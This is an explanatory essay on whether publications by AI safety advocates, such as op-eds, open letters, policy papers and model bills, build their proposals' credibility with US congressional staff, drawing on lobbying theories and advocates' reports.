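# Op-eds, open letters and policy papers by AI safety advocates: do they make proposals credible to legislators?

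## Who campaigns, with what publications, and who reads them in Congress

AI safety advocates are people and organisations that press governments to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, especially mass harm, such as from an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control. In the United States, they direct much of this effort at Congress. They meet privately with legislators and staffers (the employees of legislators and committees), and they publish opinion articles, open letters, policy reports and complete draft laws, partly to make those meetings go better. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of a small advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, wrote in a funding appeal in spring 2025 that staffers who have read about a group in the news are more likely to find its proposals credible, accept a meeting and come with an open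 mind. Whether he is right depends on what the groups ask for, what they publish and who in a congressional office reads it.

### The advocates, their demands and their opponents

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders with what they called the minimum for a federal AI law. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, and they wanted mandatory independent audits of advanced models. They also wanted any federal law to act as a floor, leaving states free to pass stricter rules. Much of the technology industry instead wants preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter.

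The Center for AI Policy had already worked out the audit idea in detail. As Green-Lowe described its model bill, private auditors would examine the most advanced general-purpose systems, and a small new government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it found them unsatisfactory. The bill would also make developers liable for catastrophic harm, require the largest data centres to know who their customers are, and let the government act immediately against an AI system that is causing a catastrophe.

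Some legislators want more than this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its main provisions would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place, and permanently ban superintelligence, which the sponsors define partly as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, 2026).

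The campaigning groups vary in age, size and boldness. Volunteers launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023 to press Congress for binding rules. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco that published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, has a separate Action Fund for political work. The Future of Life Institute, an older nonprofit concerned with several large-scale risks, issued the 2023 letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments. ControlAI began in London and campaigns in Britain and the United States against the development of superintelligence. Encode grew out of a student movement for AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a Washington advocacy group. In 2025 Green-Lowe still associated it with moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary standards, and counted his own group, the Center for AI Policy, among the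 very few willing to demand mandatory ones. By September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed binding standards, alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations that do not work mainly on AI.

A 501(c)(3) organisation, a charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts, may do only limited lobbying. Charities that choose a numerical spending test can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying without being taxed on it, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025). A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may make lobbying its sole or primary activity, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency.

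Industry groups campaign against much of what AI safety advocates propose, and some use the same kinds of publications. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants federal law to override state AI laws. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. In May 2026 a CCIA manager wrote to the governor of Connecticut asking for a veto of a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it. So a staffer who receives a policy paper from a safety group may well have one from an industry group too.

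Leading the Future, a network of political committees, works through elections instead. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among its donors, and describes its aim as a single federal law that preempts state laws. Its main opponent in the 2026 midterms was Public First, which received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, so the AI industry has funded both sides. The totals are uncertain. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Gage counts only independent expenditures in federal filings as of 6 November, and gets $44.4 million for safety and "AI populist" committees together and $27.9 million for the industry side. On either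 count, the money reaches politicians at the same time as the op-eds, so anyone crediting an article with a later vote has to account for the spending too.

### The publications

Five kinds of document recur in these campaigns. The costs below are rough and typical ones.

| Publication | What it is | Who decides whether it appears | Intended readers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed | A signed opinion article in a newspaper or magazine by someone outside its staff | The outlet's opinion editor | The outlet's audience, including staffers | A few days of work and a real chance of rejection |
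| Letter to the editor | A short signed response, usually to something the outlet has printed | The outlet's letters editor | The same audience, often a local one | An hour or two |
| Open letter | A public statement whose force comes mainly from the number and standing of its signatories | The organisers; each invited signatory decides whether to join | Journalists, officials and the public | Little writing, but weeks of recruiting |
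| Policy paper | A report that argues for a specific government action and sets out the reasons and evidence | Usually the organisation that wrote it, sometimes after outside review | Staffers, officials and specialists | Weeks or months of research |
| Model bill | A complete draft law that outsiders write for legislators to adopt or adapt | The organisation that wrote it | Staffers and committee lawyers who draft bills | Months of legal drafting, then revisions |

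An advocate can publish a policy paper or a model bill without anyone's permission. An op-ed needs an editor who has no stake in the group, and an open letter needs people willing to sign it, so a reader might learn something from the fact that either exists. Earned media, meaning news coverage an organisation doesn't pay for, involves an outsider even more, since a reporter writes the piece and chooses whom to quote. Advocates often call both op-eds and earned media "press", though an advocate who chooses every argument in an op-ed has almost no control over a news story.

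The types also overlap. The September 2026 letter is addressed to two senators, but it was published and relied on the breadth of its signatories, so it works as an open letter. A model bill can also serve as an argument. The Center for AI Policy published its first draft in April 2024 and a second a year later. To suit Republicans, the second draft relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy.

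Tax law can affect a charity's choice of format. Chung notes that an article urging the public to react to general policy positions can count as lobbying even if it names no bill, whereas nonpartisan analysis may not count. A charity can therefore publish a careful study of AI audits more freely than an op-ed that tells readers to call their senators.

### Inside a congressional office

An advocacy group that wants a member of Congress to sponsor a law on mandatory audits has to approach a small office. A House member may employ 18 full-time and four part-time staffers, and a senator's staff ranges from fewer than 20 people to more than 60, according to *The Role of Congressional Staff 2018* (2018), a guide from SGIM, a society of physicians. Many of these staffers handle constituents' problems with federal agencies, such as missing benefit payments, and don't work on legislation.

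Job advertisements give a fair picture of who does the rest. *Congressional Staff* (2025), a study by Congress's research agency, the Congressional Research Service, draws on 1,377 of them. The advertisements describe what members expect of each post, but practice differs between offices.

An email from the group would typically go to a legislative correspondent, usually an entry-level employee, who manages the mail, researches the questions in it and drafts replies. An op-ed would instead go through a press assistant, also usually junior, who compiles the daily clippings and media mentions. An article about AI audits is presumably most likely to be included if it names the member or runs in an outlet the office follows. Press secretaries write op-eds as part of their job, so people in the office know how such articles come about, and a byline alone may not impress them much.

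The group most needs to reach a legislative assistant, who meets constituents and advocacy groups, writes memos and talking points, and drafts bills and amendments. In the job advertisements that the Congressional Research Service examined, legislative assistants cover one to nine issues. An assistant who covers AI and eight other issues is unlikely to be able to work through the design of an audit regime alone, and has good reason to rely on indirect evidence about which proposals are worth studying.

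Getting a meeting is weak evidence that an office finds a proposal credible. Green-Lowe conceded that even the most unwelcome groups can often see a low-level correspondent once or twice, because an office finds it easier to humour them than to offend them by refusing. It means more if the proposal moves up to the legislative director, who supervises the legislative staff and briefs the member on policy. The Gerontological Society of America's *Congressional Staff* says the director usually makes recommendations on the pros and cons of particular issues. In the Senate, the director also oversees advice on how to vote. The chief of staff, the member's most senior adviser, weighs the proposal against the member's other priorities, and the member decides whether to sponsor a bill.

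After introduction, the bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, where the important reader is the committee counsel, a lawyer on the committee's staff. Committee staff specialise more than staff in personal offices and do not answer constituents' mail. A counsel who took up the audit bill would ask which agency should supervise the auditors, what powers it already has, and where the wording would make a lawsuit likely. Counsels also help prepare hearings and negotiate amendments. They work for either the majority or the minority on the committee, and the chair, who comes from the majority, largely controls the agenda.

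Most bills die in committee because the chair never schedules a vote. The Standard reported in November 2026 that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in both chambers, with the oversight committee in the House and the commerce committee in the Senate. If the two versions don't pass before the current two-year Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Advocates try to get around this obstacle by adding provisions to the annual defence and spending bills, which Green-Lowe called essentially the only two bills that Congress must pass every year.

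Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committee chairs in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A bill that passes both chambers will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan AI legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

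### Four judgements behind "credible"

Legislative credibility is the judgement of legislators and their staff that a proposal and its sponsor deserve time, trust and possibly support. This bundles together four judgements, and an office can reach one of them without the others:

- The group is serious. Its people know the subject, deal honestly and will answer the telephone next year.
- The problem is real. Advanced AI could cause the harm that the advocates describe, and soon enough to matter. An open letter from scientists speaks mostly to this point.
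- The remedy is workable. An agency could carry it out, companies could comply, and the text would hold up in court. Policy papers and model bills mainly address this.
- Support is politically safe. The member can back the proposal without losing voters, donors or allies needed for something else.

When staff at the Center for AI Policy raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, Green-Lowe wrote, they tended to meet "blank stares" and a quick end to the conversation, while talk of mandatory audits brought respectful interest and invitations to return. The group described the same danger in both kinds of meeting but proposed different remedies, which probably carried different political risks.

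Offices often judge that risk by looking at who else supports a proposal. One of the most common questions Green-Lowe heard was what some other group thought of his proposal, because most offices want to support only bills with a good chance of passing. Sponsors also publicise such support themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on developers of the largest models, on 23 July 2026, and five days later Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising it. In November, according to Broadband Breakfast, she released a summary of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in place. Such a revision can win over a legislator who already believed the problem was real.

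The political risk of backing AI regulation can also change for reasons unrelated to what advocates publish. Leading the Future put $8 million towards defeating Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a congressional primary in June 2026. NDTV Profit suggests that this may have been the group's most prominent success. In November Scott Wiener, who wrote a major California AI law, won a seat in the House. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A legislative director who read no op-eds that year could still have come to see backing AI regulation as safer or riskier.

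## Theories of how publication makes a proposal credible

Green-Lowe's claim about news coverage concerns the early part of a longer chain. Suppose a small group writes an op-ed calling for mandatory audits of advanced AI, and hopes that the article will eventually alter a federal bill. If publication works in the way he describes, seven things have to happen:

1. A newspaper publishes the article.
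2. A staffer in a relevant office notices it.
3. The staffer recognises the group's name when it asks for a meeting.
4. The office accepts the meeting.
5. The staffer listens with an open mind.
6. The member decides to support the proposal.
7. Someone changes the text of a bill as a result.

Green-Lowe's claim stops at the fifth step. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) likewise separates getting an idea onto the agenda from adoption, when policymakers formally choose it over competing ideas. Steps can also be skipped. An article might persuade a staffer who never meets its author, or a committee lawyer might borrow from a model bill without calling the group that wrote it.

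Five theories explain different parts of the chain, and they disagree about which offices an op-ed should affect.

### An editor's choice as a signal

A staffer who gets an email from an unfamiliar group can't tell whether its people are knowledgeable and honest. A signal is an observable act from which others can infer hidden qualities like these. It is informative only if knowledgeable, honest groups do it more often than other groups. An op-ed might be such a signal, because an editor chose it over other submissions.

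An invented example shows how much a staffer could learn from seeing that a group has published an op-ed. Suppose she thinks 10 per cent of the groups that write to her office are serious, so that 1,000 groups include 100 serious and 900 unserious ones. If 60 per cent of the serious groups and 20 per cent of the unserious ones get an op-ed published, that makes 60 serious and 180 unserious groups. Serious groups are 60 of these 240, so publication should raise her estimate of the chance that a group is serious from 10 to 25 per cent.

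How much an article raises the odds that a group is serious depends only on the ratio between the two publication rates. That ratio is three to one, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9. A second article would raise them to 9:9, a probability of 50 per cent, provided that the second editor judged independently. Having no article would lower the probability from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent, since 40 serious and 720 unserious groups have none.

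If unserious groups pay for help and 50 per cent of them get published, the published groups number 60 serious and 450 unserious, and the staffer's estimate rises only to about 12 per cent. If serious groups also pay for help and 90 per cent of them get published, the estimate reaches about 17 per cent, still well short of 25 per cent.

Help with writing and placing op-eds is easy to buy. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes a Washington industry in which think tanks employ staff to edit and place op-eds, and public relations firms do the same for smaller organisations. Former opinion editors of national newspapers ghostwrite and place articles for chief executives, politicians and celebrities. The going rate was $5,000 to $25,000, depending on the sophistication of the piece and the prestige of the outlet. These figures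 are only a rough guide, because they come from informal inquiries made for the paper and are at least eight years old.

The fee pays for a writer who knows what editors like, though the editor can still reject the piece. An unserious group can hire that writer as easily as a serious one. Paying might still signal how much a group cares about the outcome. In Rasmusen's (1993) model, a government can't verify how much an interest group values a public good, and the group's cash transfers to the government signal that value. By the same logic, a $25,000 op-ed suggests that its sponsor cares a great deal or has rich donors, but it is no evidence that the sponsor is right.

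A staffer should give more weight to an op-ed in a top newspaper if those newspapers turn away more weak authors than other outlets do. Coppock and colleagues report that scholars at the Cato Institute, the think tank where two of the three authors worked, published 944 op-eds in 2015, but only 73 of them in the ten top newspapers. Editors also choose articles for being timely, clear and provocative. They don't check whether an agency could carry out an audit regime, so publication is weak evidence that a remedy is workable.

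Under signalling theory, an op-ed therefore has its effect at the third and fourth steps, recognition and the accepted meeting. The effect should be largest when the office doesn't know the group and the outlet is hard to get into, and it should fade once staff have dealt with the group and can judge it for themselves. Coppock and colleagues mention a related possibility, that op-eds bring their authors name recognition or "buzz" in policy circles, but their experiment tested whether articles change readers' opinions, and found that they do.

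### Help for allies

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that most lobbying works by changing what legislators believe. They point out that a legislator deciding how to vote already gets cues from colleagues, party whips, committee reports and the White House, so one more signal adds little. A yes-or-no vote also doesn't require the long reports and testimony that groups supply. And studies going back to the 1960s have found that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if their job is to persuade.

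Their alternative starts from scarcity. A legislator cares about several issues, has to work at any one of them to have much influence, and lacks the time and staff to work hard on them all. A lobbyist specialises in a few issues and can offer three kinds of help:

- policy information, such as analysis of how an audit rule would operate;
- political intelligence, such as a count of which members are wavering;
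- plain labour, such as drafting a speech or an amendment.

In economic terms, lobbying moves the legislator's budget line and leaves her preferences alone.

The effect of a group's help depends on its form. Suppose a group writes a speech on AI audits that a legislative assistant would otherwise have spent ten hours on. She may well spend eight of those hours on health care instead. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a simple grant, most of which can go to other priorities. Now suppose the group's lawyer offers to work on an audit amendment for as many hours as she does. Each hour she spends on audits then yields two hours' progress, while an hour on health care still yields only one, so she has a reason to shift time towards audits. This is a matching grant, which Hall and Deardorff consider more realistic because a lobbyist can't introduce an amendment and needs the office to do its part.

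If this is right, groups would lobby their strongest allies most, undecided members seldom and opponents not at all. They would favour allies who get more done, such as committee leaders. With this help, allies would offer more amendments and approach more colleagues, but their votes may not change, since they were already going to vote the group's way. Legislators would also welcome like-minded groups that have no money or voters to offer, which matters for small AI safety charities. Hall and Deardorff cite earlier research in which citizen groups saw their reputation for accurate research as an advantage over other lobbyists. In a later article, Hall and Miler extend the argument to oversight, where lobbyists subsidise legislators who challenge an agency's decisions.

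Policy papers and model bills fit this theory easily because they are part or all of the subsidy. An op-ed fits less well, but it may still help an ally find the group. Hall and Deardorff note that offices can usually tell what a group wants from its past testimony, reports and press releases, which commit it publicly to a position. An op-ed would do the same, so a staffer who accepts a meeting after reading one may have learned that the group wants what her boss wants, but little about whether it is serious. An op-ed can also save an ally some work. Coppock and colleagues cite a claim that lawmakers routinely pass op-eds to their colleagues during debates to persuade them.

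Hall and Deardorff allow for persuasion only when the legislator has a weak preference, a public vote is likely to settle the matter, and the result is in doubt. Most bills die in committee without a vote, so these conditions will seldom hold for AI safety advocates. On this theory, an op-ed aimed at undecided members targets the wrong people for most of a bill's life.

### News as information and as an arena

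An op-ed also becomes part of the day's news, which politicians use for their own purposes. Van Aelst and Walgrave (2016), in *Information and Arena*, reviewed research on elected politicians in Western democracies and grouped these uses into two kinds. Politicians learn from the news about problems, public opinion and what other politicians are doing. They also use it as an arena to compete for attention, for themselves and for the issues they want to promote.

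Politicians can learn from the news, or they can use it, for example by citing an accident in a debate to promote a plan they already had. There is much better evidence that they use it. Several of the studies that Van Aelst and Walgrave reviewed found that politicians act on coverage mainly, or only, when it fits issues they already care about. Dutch and Swedish politicians responded mostly when the news framed an issue much as they did. Danish opposition parties asked more questions about subjects with negative coverage, especially when the stories blamed the government.

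So an op-ed on AI audits should matter most to a member who already works on AI, who can quote it at a hearing. A member focused on farm policy will probably ignore it. In this respect the theory resembles Hall and Deardorff's.

Much less is known about what politicians learn from the news. Van Aelst and Walgrave found almost no direct research on this, because scholars rarely get close enough to politicians to study how they process information. Many studies show politicians acting after coverage appears, but they may only have seen a good time to do something they already wanted to do. The claim that press coverage teaches staff to take AI risk seriously therefore relies on the part of the theory with the least evidence.

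The arena matters at the sixth step of the chain. A member may sponsor an audit bill partly because the subject is in the news and sponsorship will bring coverage, so a group that attracts reporters has something to offer. Ordinary members need the coverage more than leaders do, since journalists favour people with formal power, though less prominent politicians get coverage more easily when a subject suddenly dominates the news. One American study in the review found that the majority party in Congress mostly prefers to keep debates inside the institution, while the minority has more to gain from taking them to the press. An op-ed would then be worth more to a minority member, who can't schedule a hearing, than to a committee chair.

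### Evidence of public support

Outside lobbying means trying to influence legislators through the press and the public instead of through private meetings. Scholars used to explain it largely by groups' internal needs, such as recruiting members. In *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) gave more weight to groups' need to show legislators that they have public support. He interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers, on issues ranging from the North American trade agreement to housing for the poor. He concluded that leaders mostly went public when they believed their position was already popular, though with important exceptions. In his dissertation, using data on more than 60 groups, he also found that groups broadly in agreement with public opinion lobbied outside more than others did.

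This is also a theory of signals, but the hidden quality is public concern. A group with a popular cause needs fewer resources to fill a member's inbox than a group with an unpopular one, because many people already want to write. So a member who sees a large campaign can infer that many voters care and might punish her for ignoring them. The theory is therefore relevant to the sixth step and to whether support is politically safe.

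A single op-ed is poor evidence of constituents' concern, since one person can write it without anyone else's support. An open letter from eminent scientists usefully shows that experts agree, but few of the signatories will live in the member's district. Letters to a local newspaper from residents of the district should count for more. The evidence is also weaker if a campaign creates the concern it appears to reveal, or if a rich donor pays for most of the activity.

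Hall and Deardorff add that public pressure should affect legislators differently depending on their existing positions. In their example, a campaign by the American Lung Association makes parents of asthmatic children care more about air pollution. A legislator who already favours clean air works harder for it, because she can now claim credit with those parents. A firm opponent still votes no but goes quiet, so that the parents can't trace the damage to him. Only a legislator near the middle might change sides. Counting votes alone would therefore miss much of the campaign's effect.

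Wolton's *Lobbying, Inside and Out* presents a mathematical model in which a politician chooses how far a reform should go, while one group defends the status quo and another pushes for change. Both groups lobby privately to influence what the proposal contains and publicly to influence whether it succeeds. In the model, heavy private spending goes with compromises, and heavy public campaigning goes with comprehensive reforms. If AI policy works like this, an op-ed campaign could help an audit bill pass while industry lobbyists weaken its audit clause in private.

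### Softening up before a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon described a slower process in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, in which three streams run largely separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when events make legislators ready to act on an issue. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting chance to join the streams.

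Proposals need long preparation, which Kingdon called "softening up". *Garbage Can*, a set of university course notes, quotes his account of how people float ideas, introduce bills and make speeches, then amend their proposals in response to the reaction and float them again. Most ideas fade. The Center for AI Policy followed this pattern with the two drafts of its model bill. An op-ed is one way to float an idea, and an editor's rejection or a hostile reply can show its author what to fix.

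According to Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation based on theories of the policy process*, a proposal is more likely to survive if people see it as technically feasible, reasonable in cost, appealing to the public and compatible with decision-makers' values. The first two conditions match the judgement that a remedy is workable, and the other two are close to the judgement that it is politically safe. Publication would then build credibility by making an idea familiar and giving critics time to find its faults, even if no staffer remembers any particular article.

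Timing is important because attention moves to a problem quickly, but solutions take a long time to produce (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Cairney and Zahariadis warn that most policy windows close before anyone can use them. A group that begins drafting its audit bill after a disaster will probably be too late. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, a window can open with a new problem, a new government or a change in the national mood. It can close because the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or nobody settles on one alternative. The start of a new Congress in January 2027 might open one for AI bills, and according to the theory, proposals that staff already know by then would have an advantage.

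An op-ed published in 2024 might therefore have no effect until 2027, at the seventh step. That makes the theory hard to test, because an advocate can describe any failed campaign as preparation. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply Kingdon's ideas superficially, and sees the flexibility that makes those ideas popular as a weakness too.

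### How a large effect can shrink along the chain

More invented numbers illustrate how much the early steps might matter for law if Green-Lowe is right about them. Suppose 30 per cent of the relevant staffers notice an op-ed, and half of those remember the group's name when its email arrives. Then 15 per cent recognise the group, whereas none would have without the op-ed. The table gives the chance of each later step, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

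| Step | Staffer recognises the group | Staffer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Office accepts a meeting | 80% | 40% |
| Staffer listens with an open mind | 60% | 30% |
| Member supports the proposal | 20% | 20% |
| The text of a bill changes | 5% | 5% |
| All four happen | 0.48% | 0.12% |

An office that knows the group's name is twice as likely to grant a meeting and twice as likely to have an open mind, so the group is four times as likely to succeed there. But 85 per cent of offices don't know the name. Averaged over all offices, the chance of success is about 0.17 per cent with the op-ed and 0.12 per cent without it, which amounts to one extra changed bill for roughly every 1,850 offices the group approaches.

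Most staffers never see the op-ed, which cuts its fourfold advantage to about 45 per cent. Success is rare even after a good meeting, so that advantage raises the overall chance of success only slightly. But an op-ed takes a few days to write, and a law on advanced AI could matter enormously, so a rational advocate might still write one.

Numbers this small also limit what research can find. To reliably detect a difference between 0.12 and 0.17 per cent, an experiment would need roughly 80,000 offices in each of two groups, and Congress has only 535 voting members. Researchers can realistically measure effects on meetings or opinions, but even a clear result would be weak evidence about effects on legislation. A study that finds no effect on legislation also can't show that op-eds don't help advocates get meetings.

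In the example, publication works only by making a group's name familiar. If a campaign also persuaded members that support was safe, and so raised the chance of support from 20 to 40 per cent in every office, the average chance of success would double to about 0.35 per cent. That increase would be larger than the entire increase from recognition, because it would apply even in offices that never noticed the article.

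### What would count against each theory

If a survey found that groups with published op-eds get more meetings, signalling would explain this, and so would allies using the press to find like-minded groups. Competent groups with good contacts may also be better at getting both op-eds and meetings. A useful test has to distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing outlets is a good test of the signalling theory. Researchers could send some staffers an article as it ran in a selective newspaper, and send others the same article as a post on the group's own website. If both sets of staffers were equally willing to meet the group, the editor's decision to publish the article would be adding nothing. The theory would also be hard to reconcile with a finding that op-eds help famous groups as much as unknown ones.

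The subsidy theory predicts that, away from close public votes, a draft amendment from a group will lead allies, but not undecided members or opponents, to start working on audits. If undecided members or opponents responded this way too, that would be evidence against the theory. If allies who received such help did no more on the issue than similar allies who received none, that would be strong evidence against it.

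Van Aelst and Walgrave's account depends on politicians being selective about which coverage they take up. It would be much weaker if members with no interest in AI took up the coverage as readily as those already working on it. A researcher could test whether publicity matters beyond the facts themselves by giving some offices the facts in a private memo and letting others read them in the press. If both groups then did the same things, the media's role as a public arena would have little effect.

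Kollman's argument requires legislators to distinguish campaigns with popular support from those that are only well funded. If a well-funded campaign for an unpopular AI rule moved members as much as an equally large one for a popular rule, they would be responding to the campaign's volume or funding. And if members already knew their voters' views from good local polls, a campaign that only confirmed those views shouldn't change which positions they consider politically safe.

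A fair test of softening up needs a prediction made before the next window opens. Someone would have to list the AI proposals that have circulated for years and those that have not, then see which ones Congress takes up. If Congress took up new proposals as readily as old ones of similar quality and backing, the years of papers, op-eds and revised drafts would not have helped the old ones.

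## What advocates and congressional staff report

The advocates who ask for meetings and the staffers who grant them see most closely whether publications help. Advocates have mostly described their experience in fundraising appeals and practical guides, and staffers have mostly described theirs in surveys. The two groups rarely address the same question, because advocates discuss how to get a meeting, while most surveys of staffers cover what influences a member's decision.

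### The Center for AI Policy's claim and its record

Green-Lowe thinks some staffers change their minds as a direct result of reading an article by the Center for AI Policy or a quotation from it. He puts more weight on the indirect effect of news coverage, which he believes makes staffers more willing to trust the group's proposals, meet with the group and listen to it.

He makes this claim in a passage about op-eds and policy papers, but his phrase "read about us in the news" fits a reporter's story better than an article the group wrote. His figures don't resolve the ambiguity, because he gives no separate count of op-eds. In under two years the Center had 406 congressional meetings, and outlets such as Politico, Time and Fox News quoted it in 46 pieces of earned media. It also published 14 research papers, 122 blog posts and 70 newsletters.

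That is a lot of work for a group that never had more than ten full-time employees, but it doesn't show that the coverage led to the meetings. Green-Lowe doesn't say how many requests the group sent, how many offices refused, or whether more of them accepted after a story appeared. The 406 meetings took place over about 23 months, or roughly 53 a quarter. He says the group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, so he presumably means a few dozen staffers in key offices. If so, many of the meetings were repeat visits, and a staffer who already knows a group has little need for press coverage to establish its credibility.

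The Center also had other ways to become known. It held happy hours and expert panels on subjects such as AI and music, mainly to meet staffers who would otherwise never have heard of it. Three of its employees had each worked on Capitol Hill for at least a decade. A staffer might have accepted a meeting because of a panel, a former colleague or a story in Politico, and might not know which.

Green-Lowe says the group lost credibility when congressional offices asked pointed questions about what part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill. At times the group had nobody assigned to that work and couldn't answer well. He doesn't mention the press in this account. The group later recruited student groups, and in February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers.

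After meeting the Center, three offices accepted its edits to their bills, three quoted its endorsement in press releases, and several invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills. These actions are the best evidence that offices took the Center seriously, because politeness alone would not have required them. It is impossible to tell how much of this response was due to press coverage and how much to experienced lobbyists with a finished draft law.

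Green-Lowe also says the Center helped shift press coverage of the movement from suspicion of its wealthy funders to discussion of its proposals. He attributes this to steady work with key reporters, including giving them facts and introductions even when they didn't quote the group. He may be right, but he doesn't compare earlier and later articles. Coverage may also have changed because there were more AI bills to write about.

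Green-Lowe had a strong motive to present the record well, because the Center had about $150,000 in reserve and was spending $133,000 a month. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, his guide to the series of posts that began with the appeal, he calls the appeal partly a fundraiser but mostly a firsthand account. Many of the donors he approached turned him down. He says none shared a specific criticism, though some said that politics no longer seemed an effective way to promote AI safety. The Center closed in 2025 for lack of money. Its closure is weak evidence about its standing in Congress, since donors rather than congressional offices decided whether to fund it.

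### Meetings won by cold email

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil had between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staffers about AI risk, where he presented the Center for AI Safety's ideas. He got most of the meetings by cold email and did not need to become well known in the press first. He alone had about as many meetings in those two months as the Center for AI Policy later averaged in a quarter.

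The timing helped him, though. ChatGPT was about six months old, and Green-Lowe remembers that spring as a time when Congress panicked over warnings from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk in the middle of Wasil's two months. His experience shows that an advocate could get meetings without coverage of his own, but coverage of the subject may well have made staffers curious enough to answer. Wasil was modest about the result, and thought he had mostly got staffers to think more about AI risk and make it a higher priority.

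ControlAI used the same method in Britain with a less excited audience. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her work as a ControlAI policy adviser between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the people she briefed were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She first looked for parliamentarians interested in AI, which was slow. She reached more people through cold emails with persistent reminders. Members of the Commons typically have three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so a 45-minute briefing gave members something their offices couldn't.

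ControlAI used publications in meetings it had already secured. García Martínez usually brought a few recent articles about AI risk as a sign that the public cared, and more often than not the parliamentarian asked to keep them. She gives eight examples, from outlets such as the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Financial Times*, and only one has "Opinion" in its title. If the articles helped, it was at the fifth step of the chain, the open mind, and they didn't need to mention ControlAI to do so.

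She used the Center for AI Safety's statement in a similar way. She writes that, as an adviser at a campaigning group, she lacks the authority to convince a legislator that AI could cause human extinction, so she handed over the list of signatories and explained who the leading scientists and company heads were. Some parliamentarians replied that the executives were only exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. She then pointed to the scientists, and to employees who had given up company shares to speak freely. This is a plausible account of how an open letter lends credibility to someone who didn't write it, but she doesn't report trying the briefing without the list.

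At the end of her meetings, García Martínez asked parliamentarians to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, and one in three agreed. She advises looking for actions like this when judging whether a meeting went well, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that it wasted their time. Her advice is sensible and also applies to the Center for AI Policy's 406 meetings. However, the one-in-three figure comes from people who had chosen to answer a stranger's email, and signing committed them to less than sponsoring a bill would.

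*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the campaign had grown to 125 parliamentary signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. It compares that total with those of other British campaigns that sought endorsements from individual parliamentarians, which is useful because few outsiders know how many signatures an ordinary campaign collects. ControlAI (2026) reported that by March it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices. It also said its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Outsiders can check the signatures, but it is harder to verify that ControlAI's work led to the debates and hearings, since members who already worried about AI might have arranged them anyway.

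### How much to ask for

When Green-Lowe reported that talk of a ban or pause brought blank stares, he was defending his group's strategy. He accepted that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enact and enforce it, but he saw nothing his group could do to bring one about. He thought any binding safety requirement was already at the edge of what Congress would discuss, so the Center asked for as much as it could without losing its audience. He added that its bill would give the government the data and specialists needed to impose a pause later.

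ControlAI heard similar advice and ignored part of it. People told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never support a statement with such strong wording about extinction, but García Martínez points out that one in three did. She also has a moral objection to softening the message, because she thinks advocates who believe humanity might die out help nobody by hiding that belief.

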